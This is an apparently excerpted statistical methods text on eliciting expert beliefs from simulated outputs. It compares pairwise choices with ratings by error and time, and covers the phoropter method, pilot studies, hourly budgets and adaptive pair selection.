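2. **Training.** The expert looks at nine bar charts, all simulated at 0.67, to see how much results vary by chance alone. Casement and Kahle call this Rorschach training, after earlier work on statistical graphics. It has the same purpose as the written reminder about noisy samples in the voter study. The expert can repeat it with other values.
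3. **Proposal.** The computer draws a new value from a bell curve centred on the current one, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for a proportion. If the steps were much smaller, the expert could hardly tell the charts apart. If they were much larger, most proposals would be unrealistic.
4. **Two charts.** The computer simulates one data set at the current value and one at the proposed value, using the same random numbers for both.
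5. **Answer.** The expert presses one of five buttons: the proposed chart is more likely, the two are equally likely, or the current chart is more likely, in one of three strengths. The three strengths stand for odds of 3, 25 and 1,000,000 to 1.
6. **Move or stay.** After either of the first two answers, the walk moves to the proposed value. After the other three, it moves with a probability of 1/3, 1/25 or one in a million.
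7. **Fit.** After about 100 answers, the computer fits a belief distribution to the values that the walk visited. The expert sees a graph and a summary of the result and can look up the probability of any range.

If the expert prefers the proposed histogram, they don't need to say how strongly, because the Metropolis algorithm then always accepts it. When the data follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance, the method changes only one of the two at a time, because the expert might otherwise prefer the position of one histogram and the spread of the other.

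Using the same random numbers for both charts makes them easier to compare. If a simulated coin lands heads whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below q, coins with q = 0.50 and q = 0.55 differ only on tosses where the number falls between those values, about 5 in 100. The second coin never shows fewer heads than the first. With separate random numbers, it would show fewer in about 22% of pairs.

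Sharing the numbers doesn't remove the effect of luck. If the fair coin shows only 43 heads, the other coin may show 48 and look fairer. For the automated coin expert, sharing raises the fair coin's chance of winning against q = 0.55 from 63.5% to about 70%. Against q = 0.60, the fair coin wins about 86% of the time with or without sharing.

### How accurate the phoropter method is

The expert has only a few buttons, so the method rounds the true probability of moving to the nearest available one. Casement and Kahle used simulation to measure the resulting error for proportions, counts and bell-curve data. Their simulated expert had the beliefs someone would reach after seeing 100 observations, and worked out every ratio exactly before rounding it. They measured the error as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same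 event.

With two acceptance probabilities, 1 and one in a million, the average error was 10.5% to 12.7%, depending on the case. Adding a third probability reduced it to 4–5%, and adding a fourth reduced it to about 3%. The five buttons correspond to four probabilities because two of the buttons always lead to a move, so both have a probability of 1. As in the table of information, the first extra grade helped the most.

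These figures cover only the error from rounding. Each simulated run used 5,000 answers, whereas a real expert gives about 100. For a belief distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation between neighbouring steps of the walk is about 0.78, so 100 answers estimate the average about as well as 13 independent draws would. The estimate will typically be off by 0.014, which alone produces an error of about 11%, so with 100 answers chance matters more than rounding.

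The method also assumes that an expert who compares two charts reports the ratio of their beliefs in the two parameter values. An expert asked which chart is more likely to occur might reasonably compare the probabilities of the results instead. Someone whose uncertainty about q has a standard deviation of 0.05 should expect the proportion of heads in 100 tosses to have a standard deviation of 0.071, because luck adds to the uncertainty. If this expert compares the probabilities of the results, the belief distribution comes out at least 40% too wide, an error of about 17%. Larger data sets reduce the problem. With 1,000 tosses, the excess width would be about 5% if each chart showed exactly the expected number of heads.

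The odds each button stands for also affect the result. If an expert exaggerates so that every reported ratio is the square of the true one, the belief distribution will be about 30% too narrow. With the phoropter method, experts don't have to give a number of observations, but they still have to judge quantities, over many answers. Casement and Kahle tested the method only by simulation, so nobody yet knows how well people use the five buttons.

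### Choosing the best setting, then rating it

Muslu, Heidenreich and colleagues (2025), in *Free‐breathing phase‐sensitive inversion recovery T1‐weighted imaging*, used choices and ratings for separate purposes in a study of liver scans. They developed an MRI method that produces nine images of the same liver, each with a different inversion time, which is the delay between a preparatory pulse and the measurement. Changing this delay changes the contrast between healthy tissue and lesions. The images are real scans, but the inversion time has the same role as θ because someone has to choose its value by judging the outputs.

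Two radiologists first made forced choices between images of the same patient at two inversion times. Muslu and colleagues ranked the nine inversion times with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win over a stronger opponent earns more points. The ranking settled after about 500 choices, but the radiologists continued to 1,500, or about 42 for each of the 36 possible pairs. They did this separately for 1.5 tesla and 3 tesla scanners, and the top-ranked times were 535 and 454 milliseconds, respectively.

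The radiologists then rated the winning images and the hospital's standard images on five-point scales. At 3 tesla, the winning images got the top mark for liver–lesion contrast in 45% of ratings, compared with 10% for the standard images. At 1.5 tesla, the winning images got it in 17.5% of ratings and the standard images in 57.5%. For overall quality at 1.5 tesla, the winning images never got the top mark, while the standard images got it in 55% of ratings. The radiologists' earlier choices had identified the best of the nine inversion times for both scanners, but more choices among those times could not have shown that the best images at 1.5 tesla were still worse than the hospital's standard ones.

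The scales also separated qualities that the choices had combined. In the first stage, an image with strong contrast could win despite having many streaks. On the scales, the radiologists gave the new images clearly worse marks for artifacts, such as streaks and blurring, on both scanners.

### Asking whether the winner is realistic

One question can also combine the two steps. After each choice, or after every fifth, the expert also answers "Is the one you picked realistic?" Market researchers use a similar design, called dual response, in which people choose between products and then say whether they would buy the one they chose.

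A few such answers are enough, because they only have to locate the threshold, which is a single number. If the choices have already determined the scores, 20 separate yes-or-no ratings of outputs near the threshold locate it to within about 0.28σ, or 1.4 points on the coin scale. Locating a threshold that drifts would take more ratings.

However, the analyst can't treat the follow-up as an ordinary rating. The winner is the output that made the better impression at that moment, and that impression tends to be better than the one it would make alone. If two outputs have scores exactly at the threshold, the expert would accept each of them half the time when shown alone. When they are shown together, the expert rejects the winner only if both impressions fall below the threshold. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expert accepts the winner 75% of the time, and the rating formula would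 place its score 0.67σ too high.

The correct formula comes from this same reasoning. If the noise in the two impressions is independent and the expert doesn't form a new impression for the follow-up,

P(winner not realistic) = Φ((c − u_A) / σ) × Φ((c − u_B) / σ)

For coin outputs with 62 and 70 heads, which score −12 and −20 against a threshold of −15, this gives 23%. A "yes" is direct evidence only about the winner, but a "no" is evidence about both outputs, since the loser looked even worse.

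A single question with a "neither" button would be quicker, but when an expert rejected both outputs, it would not record which one they found more realistic, and the choice matters most for those pairs.

### Rating first, then choosing among equals

In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026) asked observers to assess 144 distorted light fields of eight scenes. A light field records a scene from many viewpoints. Observers first compared each distorted version with the original and rated it "same", "slightly worse", "worse" or "much worse". In a second session, each observer chose between two versions of the same scene that they had rated equal. To keep this session to about 25 minutes, the researchers used only pairs from the two middle grades and limited each person to 200 choices, which covered 82% of the eligible pairs on average.

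The analysis turns the ratings into choices. A version with a better grade beats one with a worse grade. If the grades are equal, each version gets half a vote, unless the observer later chose between the two. Thurstone's formula then gives every version a score, with the original fixed at zero. This method is convenient, but it treats a difference of one grade the same as a difference of three. The implied choices are also not independent. A scene with 19 versions gives 171 pairs from 19 ratings, and treating them as 171 separate answers would make the scores look far more precise than they are.

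Mahmoudpour and colleagues tested the scores on 3,545 choices by the 20 observers at one laboratory. Combined scores from a different laboratory predicted these choices better than the observers' own ratings did (an average log-likelihood of −1.06 per choice, compared with −1.12). This is good evidence that the choices added useful information. But if these are natural logarithms, guessing 50–50 every time would have scored −0.69, so both sets of predictions were too confident. One possible reason is that the test contained only pairs that the observer could not separate by rating, even where the group as a whole saw a clear difference.

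Rating before comparing is useful in an elicitation because a quick round of ratings removes the clearly unrealistic outputs, and the expert can spend the remaining effort comparing the plausible ones. This order takes some care, because an output that the expert rejects in a momentary lapse is not considered again.

### One scale for both kinds of answer

When the analyst already has ratings and choices, a single model can use both without turning one into the other. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues assume that the two formats measure the same score and that a straight line connects them:

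u = a × rating + b

The slope a converts the units of the rating scale into those of the choices, and b aligns the zero points. A third number allows the amount of noise to differ between ratings and choices. The computer estimates all three together with the scores by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable.

The straight line fitted their data well. The correlation between the scores from the two formats was 0.98 for compressed video and 0.90 for still images. The line fitted poorly only for a few of the worst still images, which scored lower from choices than from ratings. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) uses the same model but fits its three numbers separately for each dataset, because one experiment may use a scale from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100. The model also needs separate values for experts who use the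 same scale differently.

Mixing ratings and choices also puts groups of outputs on one scale when no choice compares one group with another. If an expert compares 100-toss outputs only with each other, and 1,000-toss outputs only with each other, the choices give two scales with no known relation between them. Ratings of outputs from both groups supply that relation. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues simulated two such groups, with a fifth of the ratings missing. With ten simulated observers, mixing gave a typical error of 0.207, on a scale where a difference of one unit means a 75% preference. Choices alone, with all outputs connected, gave 0.200 in about the same total time. Ratings alone gave 0.367 in half the time.

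Adding choices to ratings did not always reduce the error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reanalysed tasks with known answers from Shah and colleagues. For estimating distances between cities, the error was 0.258 with ratings, 0.304 with choices and 0.189 with both. For counting spelling mistakes, adding choices increased the error from 0.785 with ratings alone to 0.892 with both, and choices alone gave 0.953.

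## Piloting both formats to compare error and time

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compared the two formats directly, in the experiment that supplied the distance and spelling tasks Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reanalysed. The paper opens with an argument that seems to rule out choices. A person's ratings of two items also show which one they think is better, so an analyst can turn ratings into choices but can't turn choices back into ratings. Converting data never adds information (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so by this argument choices should never beat ratings.

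The argument assumes that people choose by rating both items in their heads and picking the one they rated higher. But people can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating the size of either. If they are instead asked what percentage of a box each circle fills, they have to turn an area into a number, and may do this differently from one circle to the next. Choosing directly avoids the noise this adds, so it can be more accurate than ranking the circles by their ratings.

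### Seven tasks with online workers

Shah and colleagues compared the two formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned each worker one format. In the rating version, workers entered a number for each item, such as the distance in miles between two cities. In the choice version, workers saw the same items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the higher value.

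To compare errors, the researchers turned the ratings into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. The advertising taglines and the search images had none, so their "error" is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. Guessing would give 50% in every task. The errors and times below are Shah and colleagues' revised figures from 2015. The times are medians for the whole task.

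| Task | Items | Error, choices | Error, ratings | Time, choices | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search images | 20 | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
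| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Quality of taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The revision changed the results for distances and taglines. In the 2014 figures, ratings of distances had an error of 46%, and distances showed the largest gap between ratings and choices. The revised gap is only three points. For taglines, choices had slightly lower error than ratings in 2014 (29% against 31%), but ratings have slightly lower error in the revised figures.

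With about 50 workers per format, some of the remaining gaps could be due to chance. If each item appeared in one pair, the spelling comparison uses about 200 answers per format, and its two-point gap has a standard error of about five points. The gaps for circles and piano notes are too large to be due to chance. If all the pairs in a task were equally hard, the errors imply that ratings were about 1.6 times as noisy as choices for circles, 1.5 times for piano notes and 1.1 times for distances. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' ratios for images and video, 1.24 and 1.5, are in the same range.

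Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. Choices gave a smaller squared error than ratings for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330), but ratings did slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358).

The distance result looks unreliable. The order estimated from the ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true order, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Getting 46% of pairs wrong corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, and getting 20% wrong to about 0.6. This figure is the same in 2014 and 2015, so it probably comes from the data behind the old 46% error rate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' reanalysis, in which ratings of distances did better than choices, is another reason to doubt the result.

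These workers were members of the public, and none of the tasks involved a simulation. Judging whether a chart looks like a Norwegian election is probably more like judging taglines than comparing circles. In the tagline task, workers had to weigh originality, clarity and relevance together, and choices had no advantage over ratings.

### How long one answer took

Workers finished the choice version sooner in all seven tasks, but they may also have given fewer answers. Ten photographs need ten ratings, but only five choices if each photograph appears once. If the workers compared every photograph with the next one in a chain, they made nine choices. Shah and colleagues do not give the number of pairs, so the time per choice depends on which design they used:

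| Task | One rating | One choice, if each item appeared once | One choice, if the pairs formed a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 7.2 s | 8.2 s | 4.1 s |
| Ages | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Distances | 9.0 s | 10.5 s | 5.6 s |
| Piano notes | 13.4 s | 13.2 s | 7.3 s |
| Search images | 9.3 s | 10.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Spelling | 65.6 s | 79.0 s | 45.1 s |
| Taglines | 34.2 s | 50.2 s | 27.9 s |

The experiment shows that people get through a set of items sooner by choosing than by rating, but not that a single choice is quicker than a single rating. The estimated time per choice depends on how the items were paired. If each item appeared in only one pair, a choice took longer than a rating in five of the seven tasks. If the pairs formed a chain, choices were faster in all seven, by 18% to 51%. The age task, at least, did not use a chain, because its pairs did not link all the photographs together.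 Shah and colleagues left it out of their five-worker estimates for that reason.

### What the theorem settles

Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives the better estimates from the same number of answers. Suppose that an analyst spreads n numeric ratings evenly over d items, and that each rating has noise with standard deviation σ_r. Each item gets n/d ratings, so the average squared error per item is

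dσ_r² / n

With 10 items, 200 ratings and a noise of 5 points, this is 1.25, or a typical error of about 1.1 points.

For choices, they proved an upper and a lower limit on the error of the best possible method in the worst case. Let D be the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two impressions, which is √2σ under Thurstone's Case V. If people compare every pair equally often and n is large enough, then

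0.0008κ × dD² / n ≤ squared error per item ≤ (5/κ²) × dD² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/D) × (1 − Φ(2B/D)), and B is the furthest that any item's score can lie from the average.

In both formats, the squared error is proportional to d/n, the number of items divided by the number of answers, so a small pilot can inform the choice of format for a large elicitation. If one format has the lower error with 10 items and 200 answers, it will also have the lower error with 100 items and 20,000 answers, as long as the noise and the spread of the scores stay the same.

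These limits, however, are far too loose to show which format is better. If B equals D, κ is about 0.022, and the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. Choices are then guaranteed to be better only if σ_r is more than 100 times D, and ratings only if D is more than 230 times σ_r. Any real elicitation will fall in between. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

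The information formulas used earlier give a more practical boundary between the two formats. When there are many items with similar scores, the squared error for choices is about 1.57dσ²/n. Choices therefore give more precise estimates per answer if numeric ratings are at least 1.25 times as noisy as the impressions behind the choices. Ratings were that noisy for the circles and piano notes, but not for the distances. Yes-or-no ratings contain less information than numeric ones, so choices are more precise than yes-or-no ratings whenever rating is the noisier format.

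For a single pair, one choice was worth two yes-or-no ratings. This advantage shrinks as the number of outputs grows, because rating an output helps compare it with all the others, while a choice directly compares it with only one. With eight outputs and equal noise, one choice is worth about 1.14 ratings.

### Response times for strength judgements

Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare?*, timed both formats on the same people. They showed 56 students photographs of 82 men and asked about each man's strength. Every student made 82 ratings on a seven-point scale and 82 choices, with the order of the formats balanced across students. Once the question appeared, two seconds after the photographs, students took an average of 996 milliseconds to rate and 636 milliseconds to choose.

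Choosing took 36% less time, although the paper's abstract describes it as "2/3 quicker". If the two seconds of viewing are included, the difference is 12%. The students could also decide before the clock started, and pressing one of seven keys probably takes longer than pressing one of two, even if the judgement is equally hard. Clark and colleagues use response time as a proxy for cognitive load and conclude that the students found choosing easier, but they did not ask the students how hard either task was.

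The study also compared the judgments with each man's measured grip strength. Scores from choices correlated with grip strength at 0.44, compared with 0.40 for average ratings. With only the first 28 students, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.37. Clark and colleagues suggest that choices need only half as many participants, since 28 students choosing did as well as 56 rating. But those 28 saw as many photographs in total as the 56, because each choice showed two. The saving is also less impressive because halving the number of raters lowered the correlation by only 0.03. In a second study, of 96 online participants, the correlations were 0.43 for choices and 0.38 for ratings, but the study did not record response times.

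### Studies with longer or more complex material

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) tested a task much closer to judging simulated outputs. Participants watched clips of a computer-animated figure gesturing as it spoke and judged how human-like the movements were. Three machine-learning models of differing quality had generated the gestures. Participants spent about 25 seconds on a choice page and 31 seconds on a rating page. But each rating page had two clips to rate, so one rating took about 15 seconds, much less than one choice. Participants could play both clips at once when choosing but not when rating, which may explain why choice pages took six seconds less.

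Of the 100 people who passed the attention checks, 56% preferred choosing to rating, which is not significantly different from half. Those who rated first preferred choosing, but those who chose first had no reliable preference. When averaged over 12 people, choices were more reliable than ratings, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect) of 0.77 compared with 0.62. People were no slower or faster in the second half, so there was no sign of fatigue in their times, but each person saw only 22 pages.

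Three studies from 2026 had different results on whether rating or comparing is faster. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, people took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the median times of 15 expert judges of paintings ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per pair, so rating was faster for some judges and slower for others. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* found no significant difference in time. A rating took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the captions.

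How long an output takes to view or read may explain this disagreement. To choose, an expert has to take in two outputs, while to rate, they take in one and decide where it belongs on a scale. Choosing is quicker only if skipping the scale saves more time than the second output takes. A painting takes a moment to look at but may take a while to grade, so choosing can save time. A caption or clip takes a fixed time to read or watch, so a pair takes twice as long.

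The number of answers can matter even more than the seconds per answer. The 15 experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* spent a total of about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on choices. That is roughly half an hour of rating and seven hours of choosing per person, and few experts would agree to seven hours.

### What is known about effort

There is little direct evidence on effort. Participants in the caption study called choices more natural and less ambiguous. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* reports a 50% lower rate of removal for disengagement in the choice task than in the rating task, but that is a difference of one person, with one of seven participants removed from the choice task and two of seven from the rating task.

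Elsewhere, papers mostly support the claim that choosing is easier by citing other work. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* lists it as an advantage and cites a 2005 paper by Stewart and colleagues on how people identify stimuli by comparing them with earlier ones. Shah and colleagues cite the same paper, along with one on the economic theory of consumer behaviour.

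Researchers can measure workload directly with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people score mental demand, effort and frustration after a task. Shah and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Wolfert and colleagues instead measured time, accuracy or preference, none of which shows how tired an expert would be after an hour.

Either result is plausible. Clark and colleagues argue that a conscientious rater has to remember earlier answers to use the scale consistently, while someone choosing between two outputs can forget each pair after judging it. But two charts with fifteen parties each put thirty bars on the screen, and the expert has to remember what looked odd about the first chart while examining the second. The most informative pairs are often the hardest, because the two outputs look about equally realistic. An hour of such pairs could be more tiring than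 a short study with random pairing.

### A pilot with known answers

Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items with known values and estimating the noise from those. In an elicitation, the analyst knows the θ behind every output but not which θ the expert believes in, so there is no correct answer to check against. A pilot can create one by first teaching the expert about an invented process:

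1. Pick a reference value that is well away from the values of interest, so that the pilot doesn't influence the real elicitation. For the coin, this could be q = 0.3. Show the expert about 20 outputs from this value and explain that they come from the "real" process of the pilot.
2. Choose about eight parameter values on both sides of the reference value. Simulate new outputs from these same values for both formats, so that neither format gets easier material.
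3. Give each expert four blocks of 20 questions, in the order rating, choice, choice, rating or the reverse. Decide the order at random, and balance it if there are several experts. Within each block, shuffle the questions.
4. Time each answer from the moment the outputs appear. A minimum viewing time, such as the 5 seconds per painting and 10 seconds per pair in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, discourages careless clicking but hides how fast the experts would otherwise be.
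5. After each block, ask how much mental effort it took on a scale from 0 to 100. Compare errors and times between the first and second block of each format to look for fatigue.
6. Score each output by its distance from the reference (for the coin, from 30 heads), with a minus sign in front. Then fit the rating and choice formulas to the answers. Since the analyst has set the scores, both noise levels come out in the same unit.

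Each expert gives 40 answers in each format, which takes about 21 minutes plus training, at 12 seconds per rating and 20 seconds per choice. Forty answers give a fair estimate of the time per answer but not of the noise, because an error rate of 20% measured on 40 choices has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Even with five experts and 200 answers per format, a gap as large as the one for piano notes (20% against 29%) would be only about two standard errors. If there is just one expert and the noise levels look similar, time and effort are better grounds for choosing a format.

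### A budget for one hour

Suppose the pilot gives a noise of 6 points for yes-or-no ratings and 5 points for choices, with the same times as above. The real elicitation will use eight parameter values, and the expert has one hour. That is enough for 300 ratings or 180 choices. If the analyst spreads the answers evenly, the squared error in the difference between two values' realism scores is about

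Ratings: 3.14 × σ_r² × d / n = 3.14 × 36 × 8 / 300 = 3.0

Choices: 3.14 × σ² × (d − 1) / n = 3.14 × 25 × 7 / 180 = 3.1

The typical error is the square root, about 1.7 points in both cases. The lower noise of the choices almost exactly makes up for their extra time. Other times would change the result:

| Format | Noise | Seconds per answer | Answers per hour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
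| Yes-or-no rating | 6 | 12 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Five-point rating | 6 | 15 | 240 | 1.6 |
| Choice | 5 | 12 | 300 | 1.4 |
| Choice | 5 | 20 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Choice | 5 | 30 | 120 | 2.1 |

Choices give more precision per hour than yes-or-no ratings if

seconds per choice / seconds per rating < (σ_r / σ)² × d / (d − 1)

Here the right-hand side is 1.65, so choices are a better use of the hour than ratings if each choice takes less than about 20 seconds.

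These figures hold for outputs that are near the threshold and close to each other in realism. Yes-or-no ratings lose information faster than choices as outputs move away from the threshold and from each other, so the table overstates how well ratings perform when most outputs are clearly realistic or clearly unrealistic.

Twenty yes-or-no ratings near the threshold would test whether even the best value produces realistic outputs. They would take four minutes, which would leave time for 168 choices and raise the typical error only from 1.7 to 1.8 points.

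## Selecting the simulations to show

An expert with an hour to spare can judge a few hundred outputs at most, so the analyst has to decide which ones are worth showing. For ratings, this means picking points along a line, the range of θ. For choices, it means picking points in a square, with one value of θ along each side. Half of the square is redundant, because A against B is the same question as B against A, but the number of pairs still grows quickly. Among n outputs there are

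n(n − 1) / 2

different pairs, so 10 outputs make 45 pairs and 50 outputs make 1,225. At 12 seconds per rating and 20 seconds per choice, an expert could rate 50 outputs in ten minutes but would need almost seven hours to compare every pair.

Comparing every pair is practical only for small sets. Gruschwitz, Hartung and colleagues (2023), in *Standardized assessment of vascular reconstruction kernels in photon-counting CT angiographies*, compared seven versions of CT images of leg arteries. Seven versions make 21 pairs, and each of the six radiologists judged every pair at 16 positions, which took 336 comparisons. With twelve versions, each radiologist would have had to make 1,056.

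### Starting with a grid

The simplest plan is an evenly spaced grid of parameter values. In their coin demonstration, Thomas and colleagues started with 21 values for ratings and 15 pairs for choices, then used an adaptive rule to pick the rest of the 100 questions in each format.

A grid can miss a narrow range of realistic values. If an expert accepts only outputs from values between 0.42 and 0.48, a grid with steps of 0.1 skips that range, and the expert rates every output unrealistic. Choices between pairs of outputs from the same grid would still show roughly where the range is, because the expert would usually prefer outputs from 0.4 and 0.5 to those from values further away.

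### Adaptive rules for ratings

An adaptive rule uses the answers so far to pick the next output. It needs a running estimate of the score curve u(θ), which usually comes from a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that assumes neighbouring parameter values have similar scores. For every value, including those the expert has not seen, it gives an estimated score and a standard deviation for the uncertainty. A common rule, the upper confidence bound, then picks the value with the highest

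estimate + β × uncertainty

where a larger β favours values that the analyst knows less about.

Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, explain why this rule works poorly with yes-or-no answers. Suppose value A has an estimated score 3σ above the threshold and value B has one exactly at the threshold, both with an uncertainty of 1σ. With β = 2.33, A gets 5.33 and B gets 2.33, so the rule picks A. But the expert will accept A's output about 98% of the time, and the analyst would learn almost nothing from another yes. The analyst would learn more from testing B, because its acceptance rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

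They fix this by applying the formula to the probability of a yes instead of the score. A then gets 0.98 + 2.33 × 0.05 = 1.10 and B gets 0.50 + 2.33 × 0.29 = 1.17, so the rule selects B. Fauvel and Chalk tested five rules on 34 mathematical functions with simulated answers. On each function, a rule got one point for every other rule it beat. The corrected rule got 77 points, the original 45 and random selection 12. Thomas and colleagues used the original rule for their ratings.

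These tests measured how well each rule found the highest point of a curve. In an elicitation, the analyst also has to find out how quickly realism falls on either side of that point, and so may prefer to drop the first term and pick the value where the probability of a yes is most uncertain. This can differ from the value where the answer is hardest to predict. If the analyst already knows that the expert accepts outputs from some value half the time, the analyst can't predict the next answer but would learn nothing from it. A rule that selects for unpredictable answers will keep returning to that value.

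### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

The rules for ratings do not carry over directly to choices. As *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) notes, the uncertainty about a score stays high even at values the expert has already compared, because a choice never measures a score directly. Preferential Bayesian optimisation therefore picks the two members of a pair differently:

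1. **Favourite.** The computer fits a Gaussian process to the choices so far and takes the value with the highest estimated score.
2. **Challenger.** It looks for the value whose chance of beating the favourite is most uncertain.
3. **Update.** The expert compares an output from each, and the computer fits the model again.

Thomas and colleagues used this version. In the original, described in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the computer draws a random score curve that is compatible with the answers and picks the best value on that curve, so it also tries some values other than the current favourite. In Fauvel and Chalk's tests, the version with the fixed favourite scored 141 points and the randomised one 106. Random pairs scored 21, and an older rule based on "expected improvement" scored only 23, probably because it often paired a value with itself.

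The method needs fewer questions because it assumes that neighbouring values have similar scores. On a test problem with about 900 candidate points, González and colleagues' method gave a good answer after 200 comparisons, while a method that treated the points as unrelated did not improve until it had tried every point. The saving shrinks as parameters are added, because even two parameters give a four-dimensional space of pairs.

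The main danger is that the search concentrates too early on the values that first seem best. For example, an expert may believe that a coin came from one of two machines, with biases of 0.3 and 0.7. If early answers favour 0.3, a greedy rule may select only values near 0.3 for the rest of the session, and the result will show one peak instead of two. González and colleagues observed this tendency in the expected-improvement rules they tested. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, use a rule that selects the pair whose next answer is expected to improve the estimated best value most. It often beat earlier rules, but they also found a case where it falls short. A simple safeguard with any rule is to choose every fourth or fifth pair at random from the whole range.

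These random pairs also help estimate the width of the belief distribution, because preferential Bayesian optimisation was designed to find the best value and can leave the order of the poorer values unclear.

If simulation runs are slow, the analyst may also want to reuse outputs. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) accounts for the resources needed to produce candidates and allows for pairs that the expert cannot tell apart. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), most of the methods compare each new candidate with the current winner, so 50 comparisons need only 51 runs, instead of the 100 needed to produce new outputs for both sides. But if the current winner won because of a lucky run, reusing that output gives it the same advantage in every later comparison.

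### Sorting the outputs

Sorting algorithms treat the outputs as separate items and do not use θ. Quicksort picks one output at random, compares all the others with it, and splits them into a more realistic and a less realistic group. It repeats this within each group until the whole set is in order. For 50 outputs, this takes about 260 comparisons on average instead of 1,225, provided the expert never makes a mistake.

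The algorithm saves comparisons by assuming that choices are transitive. If A beats the chosen output and B loses to it, the algorithm places A above B without asking an expert to compare them. One wrong answer can therefore put an output in the wrong group, so that it is never compared with the outputs in the right one. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It!*, suggest sorting the set repeatedly until the budget runs out, then discarding the rankings and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the individual choices.

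They tested this on people's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. After one complete sort of slightly under 1,000 comparisons, repeated sorting was as accurate as rules that calculate which pair would be most informative. Sorting took a fraction of a second to pick 10,000 pairs, while those rules took several hours. A rule that always picked the most closely matched pair got worse as the session went on, because it kept picking the same few pairs, which were almost impossible to rank.

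Researchers disagree about whether sorting is as good as calculating the most informative pair. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) states that sorting methods generally do worse. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests with 8, 16 and 32 sounds. The informative-pair method gave the most robust scores overall, but some sorting methods did better when answers were very noisy, perhaps because the noise made it hard to predict how informative each answer would be. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs.

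Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, used real judgements of images and videos. When adaptive methods used 10% of the possible comparisons, their scores typically had a correlation above 0.9 with scores from the full set. In the full set, 15 people judged every pair. For 16 images that is 1,800 answers, so 10% is 180, enough for one person to judge all 120 pairs once and half of them again. The result is therefore better evidence for using fewer observers than for showing a single expert a tenth of the pairs.

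### Random pairs that stay linked

Random pairs need no calculation during the session, and an early mistake cannot affect later questions. However, some outputs may have no connection to the rest. If an analyst draws 100 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 outputs at random, about half the time at least one output appears in no pair, and its score cannot be estimated from the choices.

To prevent this, the analyst can arrange the 50 outputs in a ring by shuffling them, pairing each with the next, and pairing the last with the first. These 50 pairs link all the outputs, even if any one answer is unusable. But outputs on opposite sides of the ring are 25 steps apart, so errors build up between them. Adding two more rings, each with a new shuffle, shortens the paths between distant outputs. This triples the number of answers and, if all pairs are about equally informative, reduces the typical error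 between the most distant outputs by a factor of about five. Asking about the original ring three times would reduce it by a factor of only 1.7.

Links matter less when the analyst fits a smooth curve over θ, because the curve connects neighbouring values even if no expert has compared them. But the fitted scores then depend more on the assumption that scores vary smoothly with θ.

### The luck of a single output

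Even when the parameter values are well chosen, an unusual output from one of them can mislead the elicitation. Suppose an analyst simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and 100 of a coin with q = 0.6, then reuses those results in every comparison. About one time in eight, the fair coin's result will be further from 50 heads than the other coin's. The automated coin expert would then choose the wrong coin every time it was shown the pair, and ten showings would look like ten pieces of evidence when there was only one. With fresh tosses for each showing, the wrong coin would be chosen in most of ten comparisons only about once in a thousand elicitations.

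More generally, if an expert gives n ratings on a numerical scale to m different outputs from the same θ, in equal numbers, the variance of the average is

σ_expert² / n + σ_simulation² / m

On the coin scale, chance in the tosses gives a fair coin's score a standard deviation of about 3 points. If noise in the expert's ratings has a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical error is 3.3 points with 12 ratings of one output and 1.7 points with one rating each of 12 outputs. Showing a new output for every question is therefore the better default when runs take little compute.

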